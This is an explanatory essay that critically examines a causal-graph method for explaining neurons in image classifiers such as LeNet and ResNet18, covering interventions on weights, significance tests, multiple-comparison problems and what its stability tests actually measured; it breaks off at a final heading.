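# How Stable Are Causal Explanations of Neurons in Image Classifiers?

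## What does it mean for a neuron to cause a classification?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, such as "white wolf", "malamute" or "goose". Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the network classifies most of its training pictures correctly. Reading these numbers gives a person very little idea of why the network classified a particular wolf as a dog.

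Interpretability researchers sometimes try to explain image classifiers by weakening or cutting connections inside a trained network, seeing how the class scores change, and keeping the parts that mattered. *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind that joins the important parts into a causal graph for each class. Such a graph is of little use as an explanation unless a slightly different experiment would have produced roughly the same one. Checking this requires first defining what a part is, what a cause is, and when two graphs count as the same.

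### Neurons, activations and logits

A neural network computes in layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

In a fully connected layer, a neuron outputs a single number, its activation. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights, the filter, slides across the image or the previous layer's output and produces a map of values, one for each position. In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues treat each map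 (a "channel") as one node of the graph and use "node" and "neuron" interchangeably. By this count, LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has 6 neurons in its first convolutional layer and 84 in its last hidden layer.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies "weight-level neurons", each of which is a single weight, i.e. one connection, rather than a whole unit. Setting one of these to zero leaves the rest of the unit working, so the results don't transfer directly to whole neurons. They do suggest that the size of a weight doesn't reliably show how important its connection is. When Chen, Yin and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude and again by how much accuracy fell on removal, the top tenth of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most.

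### Active on wolves, or needed for wolves

Suppose a neuron has a high activation on pictures of wolves and a low one on everything else. This finding is correlational because it comes from running pictures through the network and recording the activations. The causal claim is that weakening the neuron lowers the wolf score, and testing it requires weakening the neuron and measuring the score.

A neuron can be very active on images of a class and still lower that class's score. For example, a neuron in the last hidden layer might have an average activation of 4 on wolf pictures and a weight of −0.5 on its connection to the wolf logit. It then contributes −2 to the wolf logit on average, so removing it raises the logit by an average of 2. Perhaps it responds to snow, which is common in photographs of both wolves and sled dogs.

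Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how far the two come apart in real networks. For each neuron they computed a class selectivity index,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}},$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average activation on all the others. A neuron that responds equally to every class gets 0 and a neuron that responds to only one class gets 1. They then ablated neurons, which in their case meant holding the activation at zero, and measured how much the network's error on test images grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation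 was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less.

This is good evidence that high activity on a class is no substitute for an intervention, but it has limits. Morcos and colleagues measured error over all classes together, and a neuron that matters a great deal for wolves may barely affect that total. Chen and colleagues point to later work by Zhou and co-authors, which measured accuracy class by class and found that a small number of units dominated the accuracy of particular classes. That result is encouraging for drawing a separate graph for each class. Redundancy is another limit, because if two neurons carry the same information, removing either one alone does little. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that single-neuron ablation can mislead for this reason, and notes that experiments removing many neurons cumulatively had suggested that selectivity is beneficial.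 *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is also important for learning during the first passes through the training data, which no ablation of a finished network could reveal.

### Seeing and doing

Statisticians have a notation that distinguishes imposing a value from observing one. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from its direct causes and some background factors. The operator do(x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in the altered model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the operation as erasing every arrow into X in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects.

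*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) gives the example of doctors who tend to give one of two drugs to their sicker patients. The people who take that drug may die more often even if it is the better drug. To compare the drugs, we want the average causal effect, which is the expected outcome if everybody received the first drug minus the expected outcome if everybody received the second.

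The neuron that is active on wolves poses the same problem as the drug. When its activation is high, the picture probably contains a wolf, and hundreds of other neurons are then also raising the wolf logit. Forcing a value on the neuron while leaving the picture and all the earlier layers alone separates its contribution from theirs. This comparison is much easier to make in networks than in patients, because a researcher can run the same picture through the network twice, once intact and once with the change, and subtract one wolf logit from the other. A patient can't take both drugs at once, so the effect on that patient can't be observed directly.

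Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, applied this framework to the question of which inputs drive a network's output. They treated the network as a structural causal model, with each layer's neurons as functions of the layer before. Then they substituted the hidden neurons' formulas into one another until the output depended on the inputs alone. The causal attribution of an input at value α is $E[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)]$ minus a baseline, which by default is the average of that expectation over the input's range. In one test, they trained a small recurrent network on artificial sequences whose first three entries carried the class. Their method correctly gave the third entry no credit, because the network had learned to ignore it. When they replaced each entry in turn with noise, across a million test sequences, the predictions changed 1,956 times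 for the first entry, 9 times for the second and never for the third. However, the substitution eliminates the hidden neurons, so the method assigns no attribution to any of them.

### The treatment effect of weakening a neuron

Ahmad and colleagues keep the hidden neurons and intervene on the weights that lead out of them. For a picture x, the treatment effect is

$$TE(x) = \hat{y}_{\beta w}(x) - \hat{y}_{w}(x),$$

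the logit after multiplying the chosen weights w by a factor β, minus the logit with the weights untouched. All other weights stay fixed. The factor β is the kept fraction of the signal: 0 removes the connection, 1 changes nothing, and 1 − β is the size of the intervention. If the treatment effect is clearly negative, the class score falls without the neuron's full signal, and the neuron is critical for that class. If it is clearly positive, the score improves, and the neuron is a distracting one. ("Distracting" comes from the Ahmad and colleagues preprint of 2023; the published version has "noisy and harmful".)

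A neuron's effect on one picture is weak evidence of its effect on a whole class, so Ahmad and colleagues average the effect over many pictures of the class. But opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If removing a neuron lowers the score by 1 on half the wolf pictures and raises it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, the same as for a neuron that does nothing. Their significance test also accounts for the spread across pictures, but it checks whether the average differs from zero, so it would treat both neurons as unimportant.

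Because the treatment effect is measured on a single logit rather than on probabilities, it can also miss how a neuron affects the choice between two classes. Suppose weakening a neuron lowers the wolf logit by 2 and the malamute logit by 3. The neuron counts as critical for "wolf", yet weakening it makes the classifier favour wolf over malamute more than before. This would matter in a case that Ahmad and colleagues show, where ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer network, labels a picture of a white wolf "Malamute". That error depends on the gap between the two logits, which can't be worked out from the treatment effect on either one alone.

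### A whole neuron, or some of its connections

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen arrange interventions in a hierarchy. A node intervention forces a value on a variable, and everything downstream receives that value. An edge intervention forces the value along only one arrow in the causal graph, so one direct effect responds to the forced value while the others respond to the real one. A path intervention does the same for a route of several arrows. Each type includes the previous one as a special case. They illustrate edge interventions with nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking harmed the heart only through nicotine, switching a smoker to these cigarettes would affect the heart as quitting would, but leave the other effects of smoking in place.

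Morcos and colleagues performed node interventions, changing activations but not weights. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied the weights on chosen connections out of a neuron by β. They called this a path intervention, although in the stricter vocabulary it is closer to an edge intervention.

When do the two amount to the same thing? Neuron i in the next layer computes its sum as

$$z_i = b_i + \sum_k w_{ik} a_k,$$

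where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron k in the layer before, $w_{ik}$ the weight between them and $b_i$ the bias. Neuron j enters this sum only through the product $w_{ij} a_j$. Multiplying the weight by β gives $(\beta w_{ij}) a_j$, which equals $w_{ij} (\beta a_j)$, the result of multiplying the activation instead. If one scales all of j's outgoing weights, every neuron in the next layer receives exactly what it would have received from an activation of $\beta a_j$, and so everything after that is identical as well. Convolution is also a sum of products, so the argument carries over to whole maps. (It does require that every route out of the neuron has a weight to scale. Residual networks such as ResNet18 also have shortcuts that carry some signals forward unweighted, and scaling the next layer's weights leaves those signals at full strength.)

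Scaling only some of the outgoing weights breaks the equivalence, because some neurons then receive $\beta a_j$ while others receive $a_j$, and no single activation can produce both. This difference can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose neuron j has an activation of 2 and feeds two neurons, A through a weight of 3 and B through a weight of 4, with no other inputs, and the wolf logit is A minus B. Before any weights are scaled, the logit is 6 − 8 = −2.

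| Intervention on neuron j | A | B | Wolf logit | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | −2 | – |
| Halve both outgoing weights, or halve the activation | 3 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Cut both outgoing weights, or set the activation to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Cut only the connection to A | 0 | 8 | −8 | −6 |

Neuron j is distracting overall, but critical if judged only by its connection to A. The method of Ahmad and colleagues can produce this discrepancy because it works backwards from the class and, below the last hidden layer, cuts only the connections that lead to neurons it has already found critical. In this example, it would cut the connection to A but not the one to B. A "critical" neuron in such a graph therefore supports the class through the other critical neurons, but its total influence on the class may be smaller or even of the opposite sign. The problem doesn't arise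 in the last hidden layer, where each neuron has just one connection to the logit in question.

### Five meanings of "stable"

Calling an explanation stable means that something stayed the same while something else changed. Papers differ in what they change, and they use "stable" for at least five different claims. A stable explanation isn't necessarily correct. For example, a procedure that ignored the images and always returned the first ten neurons of each layer would be perfectly stable.

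- The same neurons come out under another intervention size. The network and the pictures stay fixed, and one compares, say, halving the signal with removing it.
- The same neurons come out in a repeated run. If the network, the pictures and β are all fixed, this is close to trivial, because the same arithmetic gives the same answer. A repeat is informative only about whatever the researcher draws afresh each time. Ahmad and colleagues drew β afresh, so their repeated runs are really a test of the first kind.
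- The same neurons come out with other pictures of the same class. Ahmad and colleagues found their graphs with one set of pictures and evaluated the explanations on another. This checks whether an existing graph remains useful on new pictures, which is a different matter from whether the new pictures would have led to the same graph.
- The same neurons come out of a retrained network. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on the same pictures, varying the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate, and the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Even the degree to which a network relies on single neurons can thus change with retraining. And neuron 12 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another, so somebody has to decide what "the same neuron" means before testing this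 at all.
- The explanation survives slightly noisy inputs. Ahmad and colleagues added random noise to each picture and recorded how far the resulting explanation, a map of the important image regions, moved relative to the change in the picture, taking the largest value over ten random draws. They kept the graph fixed throughout, so a good result here is about the maps and leaves open whether noisy pictures would have changed the choice of neurons.

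## How do path interventions build a causal graph?

Ahmad and colleagues build the graph for a class backwards, from the class's logit towards the pixels.

### The algorithm

Suppose we want the graph for class k and have n pictures of that class. The procedure is:

1. Start at the last hidden layer. The only target is the logit of class k.
2. For each neuron j in the layer, multiply the weights on its connections to the targets by β = 0. Leave all other weights alone and run the n pictures through the network.
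3. For each picture, subtract the logit that the intact network gives. The result is n treatment effects for neuron j.
4. Test at the 5% level whether the average effect differs from zero.
5. If the average is significantly negative, add the neuron to the graph as critical. If it is significantly positive, put the neuron on a separate list of distracting neurons. Otherwise, treat it as neutral and leave it out.
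6. Make the critical neurons the new targets, move one layer down, and repeat from step 2 until there are no layers left.

In symbols, let T be the current set of targets and $w_{Tj}$ the weights from neuron j to those targets. With β = 0, the treatment effect on picture x becomes

$$d_j(x) = \hat{y}_k(x;\ w_{Tj} \to 0) - \hat{y}_k(x),$$

and the usual test statistic for n such effects is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar{d}_j}{s_j/\sqrt{n}},$$

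where $\bar{d}_j$ is the average effect and $s_j$ the standard deviation of the effects. With 100 pictures, the average is significant at the 5% level if $t_j$ lies below −1.98 or above 1.98.

Ahmad and colleagues write the criterion as P{TE = 0} < α, with α = 0.05. A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of getting an average effect at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. It can't give the probability that the neuron has no effect, which is what the notation seems to express. So a neuron that fails the test may still have an effect that the available pictures don't establish.

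Step 2 cuts all of a neuron's connections to the targets at once, so it needs only one intervention per neuron. The standard LeNet has 120 neurons in its first fully connected layer (fc1) and 84 in its second (fc2), so this takes 120 interventions instead of the 10,080 needed to test each connection separately. However, below the last hidden layer, the selection step never tests a connection on its own. An arrow in the finished graph from an fc1 neuron to an fc2 neuron means that both neurons passed their tests, but the connection between them may contribute nothing.

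Because distracting neurons never become targets, the algorithm can also miss a neuron entirely. If a neuron in fc1 helps the class "3" only by suppressing a distracting neuron in fc2, the algorithm classifies the fc1 neuron as neutral.

### The LeNet graphs for 3 and 8

In their supplement, Ahmad and colleagues show two graphs in full, both for LeNet on handwritten digits. For the digit 3, the algorithm first cuts each of the 84 connections from fc2 to the "3" logit, one after another, and finds that 13 fc2 neurons are critical. For each fc1 neuron, it then cuts the 13 connections to those critical neurons and leaves the other 71 intact. Eight fc1 neurons are critical, and they become the targets for the second convolutional layer (conv2). The 8 critical channels in conv2 then become the targets for the first convolutional layer (conv1), where 3 of the 6 channels are critical.

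The same procedure for the digit 8 gives 14, 12, 4 and 3 neurons. Each graph contains about one in seven of LeNet's 226 hidden neurons.

| Layer | Neurons in layer | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Shared | Expected overlap of random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 (31, 47, 70, 71, 80) | 2.2 |
| fc1 | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 (34, 69, 83) | 0.8 |
| conv2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 (4, 6, 7, 10) | 2.0 |
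| conv1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 (0, 2, 4) | 1.5 |

The last column gives the average overlap between two sets of these sizes drawn at random from the layer. The real overlap is larger in every layer, though random sets would overlap at least as much about 3 to 5% of the time in each. The two graphs therefore probably have more in common than chance would produce, but no single layer is overwhelming evidence of this.

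The graphs for 3 and 8 are fairly class-specific in the fully connected layers but barely so in the layers near the input. Of the 22 fc2 neurons that appear in at least one graph, 5 appear in both. In conv2, the critical channels for 8 are a subset of those for 3, and in conv1 the two sets are identical. This makes sense if the first layer detects strokes and edges that many digits share. But a conv1 channel that both digits need can't by itself explain why the network read a picture as a 3 rather than an 8. The digits 3 and 8 are unusually similar in shape, so a pair like 1 and 8 might share fewer neurons.

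### Which spread does the test use?

For the test in step 4, Ahmad and colleagues use a z-test in the 2023 preprint, on the grounds that the null distribution is approximately Gaussian when there are many samples. They use a two-sided t-test in the published version. The change barely matters with 100 pictures, as the threshold moves from 1.96 to 1.98.

A more serious question is which variance the test uses. In the supplement, Ahmad and colleagues describe a test that takes into account "the mean and variance over all possible changes in one subgraph", where a subgraph is the part of the graph between two neighbouring layers. This could mean that the variance comes from all the neurons of a layer together, but the formula for $t_j$ above uses only the variance of neuron j's own effects.

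The two readings can lead to opposite selections of neurons. Suppose two neurons, P and Q, are tested on 100 pictures, and the effects pooled over the whole subgraph have a standard deviation of 1.

| Neuron | Average effect | Standard deviation of its effects | t with its own spread | t with the pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.02 | 0.05 | −4.0 (critical) | −0.2 (neutral) |
| Q | −0.5 | 3 | −1.7 (neutral) | −5.0 (critical) |

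If each neuron's effect is measured against its own spread, a neuron with a tiny but very regular effect counts as critical, while one with a large but irregular effect, such as Q, does not. Yet Q is the more interesting of the two for most purposes, since it could be a neuron that matters a lot for wolves seen from the front and very little for the rest. Using the pooled spread instead sets the same minimum effect size for every neuron in the layer.

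In the last hidden layer, the per-neuron reading has a strange consequence. Cutting neuron j's connection changes the class logit by exactly

$$d_j(x) = -w_j\, a_j(x),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on the connection and $a_j(x)$ the neuron's activation. The weight is the same for all pictures, so it multiplies the average effect and the standard deviation equally, and its size cancels out of $t_j$. A neuron with a weight of 0.001 passes the test exactly as easily as one with the same activations and a weight of 1.

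The test result then depends only on the sign of the neuron's weight and its pattern of activations. If the layer uses ReLU, activations are never negative, so a neuron with a positive weight counts as critical once it is active on enough pictures. Even a neuron with the same positive activation on 4 of 100 pictures and zero on the other 96 gets a t of −2.03, which is significant. In this layer, the per-neuron test therefore mostly detects whether a neuron is active on the class at all. Interventions were supposed to improve on this kind of correlational finding, but here they add little more than the sign of one weight.

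The published graphs are weak evidence that Ahmad and colleagues used the pooled reading. Under the per-neuron reading, and assuming ReLU, the critical fc2 neurons for the digit 3 would be nearly all those that have a positive weight to the "3" logit and respond to more than a handful of 3s. Thirteen out of 84 looks low for this, unless most of the layer is inactive on 3s, which is possible.

The graphs do rule out a third reading, in which a neuron is critical if its average effect is an outlier among the averages of its layer. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about 26% of any set of numbers can lie 1.96 or more standard deviations from their mean. But half of the neurons in conv1 are critical for each digit, and half of those in conv2 are critical for the digit 3.

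### Hundreds of tests at the 5% level

The algorithm runs one test per neuron. The preprint, the published paper and the supplement report no correction for the number of tests. In the supplement, Ahmad and colleagues describe the test as controlling the type I error, which is declaring an effect where there is none. A 5% significance level controls this error for each test separately, but doesn't limit the number of such errors in a whole layer.

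The last stage of ResNet18 has 512 channels per layer. Suppose that none of the 512 had any average effect on the class. We would then expect

$$512 \times 0.05 = 25.6$$

significant results, so about 26 false positives. The test is two-sided, so about 13 of them would enter the graph as critical neurons and the other 13 would go on the list of distracting ones. Neurons in a layer tend to respond together, and this makes the number vary more from one set of pictures to the next, but the expected number is still 26.

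The problem is smaller in LeNet, but not negligible. Even if hardly any of the 120 neurons in fc1 had an average effect on the "3" logit, the test would label about three of them critical, compared with eight in the published graph.

Truly null neurons are probably rare, because almost any change to a network changes the logit a little, and the average over pictures will seldom be exactly zero. In the last hidden layer of a ReLU network, the effects of one neuron all have the same sign, so their average is zero only if the neuron or its weight is dead, and a dead neuron can't produce a false positive. The calculation with 512 null neurons is therefore more relevant one layer further down, where a neuron can raise the logit on some pictures and lower it on others. Even there, I'd treat 26 as the worst-case result. But if nearly every neuron has some effect, passing a test for "not exactly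 zero" is little evidence that a neuron is important.

Statisticians have two standard remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 512 neurons, each p-value must be below about 0.0001, so the average effect must be at least about 3.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the layer at 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. It sorts the p-values from small to large, finds the largest rank r for which the r-th p-value is at most r/512 × 0.05, and selects every neuron up to that rank.

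*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is a position paper about what happens without such safeguards. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain regions because they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. It correlates many summaries of the model's activations on 300 IMDb film reviews with whether each review was positive. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05, although the model has learned nothing. According to the paper, a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction should remove them.

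Such corrections are practical for single neurons. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to particular concepts in models for tabular data, computes two p-values for each pair of neuron and concept and applies a Bonferroni correction to the smaller one. These p-values test for association rather than the effects of interventions, but the correction would be calculated the same way for treatment effects.

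*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. In an untrained ReLU network, the effect of cutting a connection to a logit is still −w·a. This effect is real and has the same sign on every picture, so even with a correction, the per-neuron test would find plenty of significant neurons at any reasonable threshold. It would return a graph for the class "3" from a network that can't recognise a 3. Ahmad and colleagues report no graphs for untrained networks. A comparison would show how much larger or more concentrated the effects are in the trained network.

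In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) also work downwards from a class logit in the image classifiers ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, but without a significance test. They keep a fixed number of neurons for each target, by default the 16 with the highest importance scores. They define what a neuron represents as the 50 image patches that activate it most, and look for the neurons in the layer below whose removal would change this set the most. Searching all combinations would take far too long, so they rank neurons by a gradient-based score. They compared each selected set of neurons with 100 random sets of the same size, and only a few random sets changed the patches more.

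Using a fixed number of neurons avoids the problem of p-values, but the choice of number is also arbitrary. Every target gets 16 neurons, whether it depends on three or sixty. Cao and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between a simple graph and a complete one.

### How a mistake travels down

The algorithm never returns to a layer it has finished. The critical neurons in one layer determine which connections it cuts in the next, so any mistake in an upper layer changes the experiments in all the layers below it.

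Suppose that two neurons in fc2, A and B, both support the class, with weights of 2 and 3 to its logit. A neuron j in fc1 currently lowers A by 1 and raises B by 1. With both A and B as targets, cutting j's connections raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1, which changes the logit by

$$2 \times 1 + 3 \times (-1) = -1,$$

so j is critical. Now suppose that B narrowly failed its test because its effects varied a lot between pictures. The algorithm then cuts only the connection from j to A, the logit rises by 2, and j is distracting. It disappears from the targets, and the algorithm tests the channels of conv2 without touching their connections to j. Some of those will change category too.

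In the last hidden layer, wrongly omitting a neuron tends to be worse than wrongly including one. Including a neuron whose weight to the logit is close to zero does little harm, because changes to it barely affect the logit. Omitting a target removes real paths from the experiment, as happened with B. The difference is less clear in earlier layers, where a wrongly included neuron may have large effects that cancel on average.

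The Bonferroni correction sets a stricter threshold, which means fewer false positives but more omissions, and the omissions change what the algorithm measures in every later layer. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure seems a better compromise, but I would want to see how much the lower half of a graph changes when the threshold for the upper half moves from 5% to, say, 1%. Ahmad and colleagues used 5% in all their experiments.

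A wrong target has less effect in the approach of Cao and colleagues, who select the neurons below each target separately. It can add as many as 16 wrong neurons, but it doesn't change the selection for the other targets. Ahmad and colleagues treat all the targets as one group, so adding or removing a target changes the intervention for every neuron in the layer below.

### Shortcuts and running times

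Even with grouped targets, the algorithm has to run every picture through the network again for each neuron. LeNet needs 226 interventions, so 100 pictures require about 22,600 runs. Ahmad and colleagues timed the algorithm for one class and 100 pictures on a single Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Network | Training data | Time for one class |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 23 s |
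| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 27 s |
| ConvNeXt (tiny version) | ImageNet | 19 min 3 s |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 32 min 13 s |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 34 min 37 s |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 44 min 6 s |
| ResNet50V2 | ImageNet | 2 h 54 min 1 s |

The computing time is manageable for a few classes. The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and graphs for all of them would take about 24 days for ResNet18 and four months for ResNet50V2 on the same card. The computing time also discourages repeating the whole analysis with other pictures or thresholds, which would be necessary to find out how stable the graphs are.

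The times for the larger networks already reflect a shortcut. In MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt, Ahmad and colleagues skip the 10% of weights in each layer whose size is close to the layer's average. They reason that these weights are probably similar to one another, so intervening on all of them would waste computing time.

I don't find this convincing. Two connections with weights of the same size can start from neurons that respond to completely different things, and a connection's effect depends on the activation it carries as well as its weight. The results of Chen, Yin and colleagues also suggest that size is a poor guide to what one can ignore. The shortcut may also remove some neurons less completely than others, if they keep connections to the targets whose weights are near the average. Ahmad and colleagues don't compare graphs with and without the shortcut. ResNet18 would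 be a good network to test this on, since its full graph takes little more than half an hour.

### Skip connections

The algorithm treats a network as a chain in which each layer feeds only the next. This is true of LeNet, but the four larger networks all contain skip connections (the shortcuts mentioned earlier), which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Ahmad and colleagues don't mention skip connections in the paper or the supplement, and the algorithm has no rule for a neuron that sends its output to two places.

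Cutting only some of a neuron's connections can put it on the wrong list. Suppose a channel adds 5 to the wolf logit through the skip connection and subtracts 1 through the next convolution. Removing the channel entirely would lower the logit by 4. If the algorithm cuts only the connections into the next convolution, the logit rises by 1, and the algorithm adds the channel to the list of distracting neurons.

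How often this matters depends on how much of the signal takes the skip connection. In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) measured this for each channel of a block. Longon generated one image that strongly excites the signal arriving through the skip connection and another that strongly excites the signal computed by the block, then divided the channel's final output on the first image by its output on the second. A ratio well above 1 means that the old signal mostly passes through, a ratio near 1 means that the two signals mix, and a ratio well below 1 means that the block overwrites the old signal.

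In the last block of ResNet18, every channel had a ratio below 0.25. The ratios varied much more in the earlier blocks of the same type, where some channels mostly passed the old signal on. Overwriting dominated in the blocks that halve the resolution of the maps.

This is fairly reassuring for the ResNet18 example in the paper. Ahmad and colleagues show neurons from the connection between the two convolutional layers of the last block. A channel in the first layer can reach the logit only through the second, so cutting the weights between them blocks the right route. Channels entering the block can also bypass both layers through the skip connection, but by Longon's measure that route matters little there. Misclassified neurons are more likely in the middle of the network, where a channel can affect the logit largely through skip connections that the intervention leaves open. Longon measured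 responses to synthetic images rather than effects on a class logit, so his ratios suggest where to look for misclassified neurons but can't be used to count them.

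## What did the repeated-run tests measure?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the neuron selection 1,000 times to test whether it depends on the intervention. In a separate test, they added noise to pictures and measured how much the explanation maps changed. The method did very well in both tests. The strength of this evidence depends on what changed between runs.

### A thousand runs, from removal to halving

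For the 1,000 runs, Ahmad and colleagues drew β at random from the interval between b − 0.01 and b + 0.01 instead of setting it to 0. The centre b moved steadily through the range from 0.01 to 0.5, taking 100 values with 10 runs each. They tested ResNet18, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and the tiny version of ConvNeXt, and recorded each neuron's appearance frequency, the percentage of runs in which the algorithm selected it.

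They report that 98% to 100% of the neurons appear in every experiment, regardless of β. They conclude from this that the method is not sensitive to the choice of intervention, and that a neuron's effect remains significant even when its signal is only halved.

The 10 runs at one value of b are close to being copies of each other:

| Centre b | β in the 10 runs | Signal removed | Largest deviation from the central intervention size |
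|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 98 to 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 89 to 91% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 74 to 76% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 49 to 51% | 2.0% |

Suppose a neuron has a t of −2.5 at b = 0.5. Even if a 2% larger or smaller intervention changed its average effect by 2% and left the spread alone, t would stay between −2.45 and −2.55, safely beyond the threshold of −1.98. Only a neuron that is almost exactly on the threshold, or one whose effect changes unusually steeply at that β, can come and go within the 10 runs. (In the last hidden layer, not even a neuron on the threshold can do so if the test uses each neuron's own spread, because the intervention size then cancels out of t.)

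Neighbouring values of b are also very similar. If b moves in even steps, each step is about 0.005, and the interval for one b overlaps the next by three quarters of its width. So the 1,000 runs in effect vary one number from 0 to about 0.5. A few dozen evenly spaced values of β would have covered the same range.

It is also unclear what one run consisted of. On one graphics card, 1,000 complete graphs would take weeks or months for each network, even for a single class. Ahmad and colleagues may have used more hardware, fewer pictures or only some of the layers. The published description does not specify whether each run rebuilt the graph from the top or took its targets from the finished graph with β = 0. If the targets stayed fixed, a change in one layer could not affect the layers below, so the test would miss errors that spread down the graph.

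### 98% of what?

The percentages are based only on neurons that the algorithm selected at least once. Suppose a layer has 512 channels, and the algorithm selects 100 of them in at least one run and 98 in every run. The result is 98%, because the 412 channels it never selected don't count.

This measure is strict because it gives no credit for channels that the algorithm rejected in every run. If Ahmad and colleagues had also counted those as agreement, the same layer would have scored 510 out of 512, or 99.6%. An algorithm that selected half of the channels at random would score very low on the strict measure, because over 10 runs it would select nearly every channel at least once and hardly any channel all 10 times.

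A result of 98% would be extraordinary if the runs were independent. For 98% of the neurons to get through 1,000 runs without a miss, the chance of missing a neuron in any one run would have to be about 1 in 50,000. Measurements with any sampling noise are rarely that reliable, but the same calculation repeated on the same inputs easily can be.

The measure also hides instability that is concentrated in one layer, because Ahmad and colleagues show a single distribution for each network, pooling all its layers. If 1,000 neurons appear at least once and 20 of them are unstable, those 20 could be scattered across the network, or they could make up nearly a third of a 64-channel layer near the input. In the second case, the pooled distribution would make that layer look much more stable than it is.

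Appearance frequency could also miss changes in the sign of a neuron's effect. Ahmad and colleagues count "causal nodes", and elsewhere in the paper they define a node as causal if its effect differs significantly from zero in either direction. By that definition, a neuron could be critical in some runs and distracting in others and still have an appearance frequency of 100%. They may have counted only critical neurons here, but they don't say so.

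### Agreement within a range and between ranges

The results appear in five panels, each covering a range of β values, from 0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 0.5. Each panel directly shows agreement only within its own range. In principle, the algorithm could select neurons 1 to 50 in every run with β below 0.1 and neurons 51 to 100 in every run with β above 0.4. Both panels would then show perfect stability, even though the graphs from the two ranges shared no neurons.

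This can't have happened if the panels really cover the whole of their ranges. Neighbouring ranges meet at a common β, and there the algorithm must select the same neurons on both sides, because the calculation is the same. If at least 98% of the neurons in each panel appear in all of that panel's runs, the selection can change by at most 2% between one end of a range and the other. Over five ranges, the changes can add up to at most

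$$5 \times 2\% = 10\%.$$

So at least 90% of the neurons selected at β = 0 or β = 0.5 would be selected at both. That is lower than 98%, but still good agreement.

However, Ahmad and colleagues write that the panels show "a few samples of β", and the intervals are 0.02 wide in their text but 0.1 wide on the panels. If each panel covers just one value of b, the panels leave gaps of about 0.08 between them, and the results don't limit what could change inside those gaps. Comparing the graphs at β = 0 and β = 0.5 would settle the question with two runs per network.

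Under either reading, all 1,000 runs used a strong intervention. β could not exceed 0.51, so the intervention always removed at least 49% of the signal. Ahmad and colleagues allow any b below 1 in their definition, but they report no runs with weaker interventions such as β = 0.9, which removes only a tenth of a neuron's signal. Their conclusion that the choice of intervention doesn't matter therefore covers only the stronger half of the possible interventions.

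Within that half, the test is useful because removing a neuron completely may push the later layers into states that no real picture would produce, and the algorithm might select neurons for their effects in those states. If it selects nearly the same neurons when the signal is only halved, this becomes less likely.

### The same pictures every time

Apart from β, Ahmad and colleagues report no change between runs. They don't describe drawing new pictures or training the network again.

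A neuron with no average effect on the wolf logit across wolf pictures in general can pass the significance test by luck if it happens to lower the logit on these 100 pictures. It will do so again in the next run, because the pictures are the same. False positives can therefore have an appearance frequency of 100%, just like neurons with a real effect. Testing on new pictures would reveal many of these false positives.

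For the same reason, even an untrained network might do well on this test, since its weights, however meaningless, are also the same in every run.

### From "might indeed be" to "truly"

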